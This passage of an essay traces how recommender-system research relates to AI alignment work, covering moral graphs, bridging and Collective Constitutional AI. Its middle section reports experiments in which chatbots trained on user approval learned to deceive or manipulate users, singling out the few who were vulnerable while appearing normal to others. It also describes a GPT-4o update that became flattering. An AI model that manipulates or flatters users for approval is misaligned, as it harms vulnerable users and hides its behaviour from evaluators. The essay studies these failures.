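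Klingefjord and colleagues credit the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang for their conception of values. They mention the recommenders of Twitter and Instagram as examples of systems with a huge influence on society, but they do not present their method as a development of recommender research. Their method resembles the 2021 agenda's call for informed, deliberative judgement because both draw on an older idea from alignment research, coherent extrapolated volition, which holds that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Stray and colleagues cited work on this idea for their 2021 proposal, and Klingefjord and colleagues discuss it and offer the moral graph as a more transparent alternative.

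### Chatbots trained to please

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings resembles a recommender that learns from their clicks, and some researchers have studied both. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Carroll and Dragan had already worked together on preference shifts in recommenders and on the Twitter audit.

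In the new experiments, the models learned to manipulate or deceive some users because doing so earned better ratings. In a simulated therapy conversation, for example, a model could gain approval by encouraging a harmful habit. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, a model could learn to identify them and behave normally with everyone else, so an average score would have hidden the problem. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

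The users were simulated, so the experiments show what training on approval can teach a model, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The experiments are still the clearest continuation of the recommender work. The example of Bob and the conspiracy theories illustrates the same incentive.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model excessively agreeable. ChatGPT praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Its A/B tests had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

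This failure closely resembles clickbait in recommender systems. OpenAI optimised a sign of approval, and the A/B test favoured the result because users liked it in the short term. But the resemblance does not show that OpenAI learned from recommenders. It presented the episode as a lesson from its own training and testing, and language-model researchers already had warnings from their own field. In 2023, a team at Anthropic had reported that human raters sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one.

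### Should a chatbot company be paid for well-being?

Researchers have begun to study whether people who use chatbots more are better off, as earlier studies did for feeds. In a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people, published in 2025, a team from MIT and OpenAI measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot did worse on these measures. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether the chatbot used text or voice, but not the amount of use, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk to it more.

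Edelman and colleagues cite this experiment alongside a warning that an assistant trained to maximize engagement could make vulnerable people dependent and isolated. The experiment did not test such an assistant. As with feeds, the concern is plausible but goes further than the evidence.

They also suggest a commercial remedy in which an intermediary representing thousands of users would pay an AI company according to how much its assistant improved the users' lives by their own standards. This would replace payment by subscription or engagement. It goes further than Stray's 2020 proposal to judge product teams by well-being, because an outsider would make the assessment and the company's income would depend on it.

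The plan would run into the measurement problems that recommender companies already face. Most ranking changes have small effects on well-being, and an intermediary with a few thousand clients could easily miss an effect of that size. Chatbots may have larger effects than changes to a feed, but a company paid according to its users' answers would have a reason to influence those answers. Edelman and colleagues list both the difficulty of measuring qualitative benefits and the danger of manipulation among their open questions.

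### Public input and bridging

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tested public participation with Collective Constitutional AI. In ordinary constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, a language model uses them to judge possible answers, and the developer trains the chatbot on those judgements. For the collective version, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for public consultation.

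Polis groups people by how they vote and can look for statements that every group supports. One way to score a statement is to multiply together the shares of each group that agree with it. If 95% of one group and 20% of another support a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although its average support is only slightly greater.

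Klingefjord and colleagues identify this as bridging and point out that Community Notes follows the same principle. Research on bridging has drawn on both Polis and Community Notes, but that does not mean Anthropic took its method from a social network. Taiwan had used Polis for public consultations since 2015, years before Twitter tested Community Notes under the name Birdwatch. The calculations also differ, since Community Notes does not sort its raters into groups.

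Klingefjord and colleagues reject bridging as a way to choose a chatbot's values. They think people's values improve with experience, and that looking for common ground favours "the fat middle of wisdom" over its "forward edge". They also complain that the method produces vague principles, such as "The AI should be fun". A Community Note concerns a particular post, so people who agree about it probably agree on something specific. But a principle has to cover millions of conversations, and it may win broad support because each voter imagines a different application.

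To compare the two approaches, the researchers ran two Polis consultations with similar samples of Americans. Participants in the moral graph process gave higher ratings on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. But the researchers had designed the moral graph process themselves, and an enjoyable personal interview could raise ratings even if it didn't lead to a better decision.

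Public input had a small effect on a commercial chatbot. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, about making answers accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Most of the constitution still came from the company, but no recommender operator appears to have made a comparable change to a deployed ranking.

### Did alignment research need recommenders?

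A sceptic would say that alignment researchers could have reached all these ideas without recommenders. Sen criticised economists' reliance on revealed preferences in 1973, and Kenneth Arrow's work on combining individual preferences dates from 1951. Through RLHF, researchers saw directly what happens when a machine learns to please its raters. Joe Edelman, who led *Full-Stack Alignment*, gave a talk called "Is anything worth maximizing?" in 2016, five years before the recommender agenda appeared.

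The two fields arrived at the same voting rule, the Borda count, by coincidence. The food-donation service in Pittsburgh used it to combine its participants' models. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, later research showed that RLHF in effect also uses a Borda count when it pools many people's judgements. Hadfield-Menell knew of both, because he co-wrote that research and worked on the 2021 agenda, which describes the Pittsburgh project. But the developers of RLHF had not set out to copy a voting rule, and the equivalence is a mathematical property of the method they built.

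Citations may understate how much researchers influenced each other in conversation. Stray is thanked in one of these papers, and Aviv Ovadya, who helped develop the idea of bridging, gave feedback on the moral graph. Even so, the record suggests that alignment research borrowed little from the 2021 agenda itself. *Full-Stack Alignment* cites the agenda once, to support a complaint about companies, and the methods described here have better-documented origins in philosophy, public consultation and alignment research.

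The sceptic's argument is less convincing for user manipulation. Carroll and Dragan studied this problem first in recommenders and then in chatbots. They were alignment researchers throughout, so the idea did not have to pass from one research community to another. Recommenders did serve as the testing ground Vendrov and Nixon had hoped for on this problem, although Carroll and Dragan's main experiments on preference shifts used simulated people rather than millions of real users.
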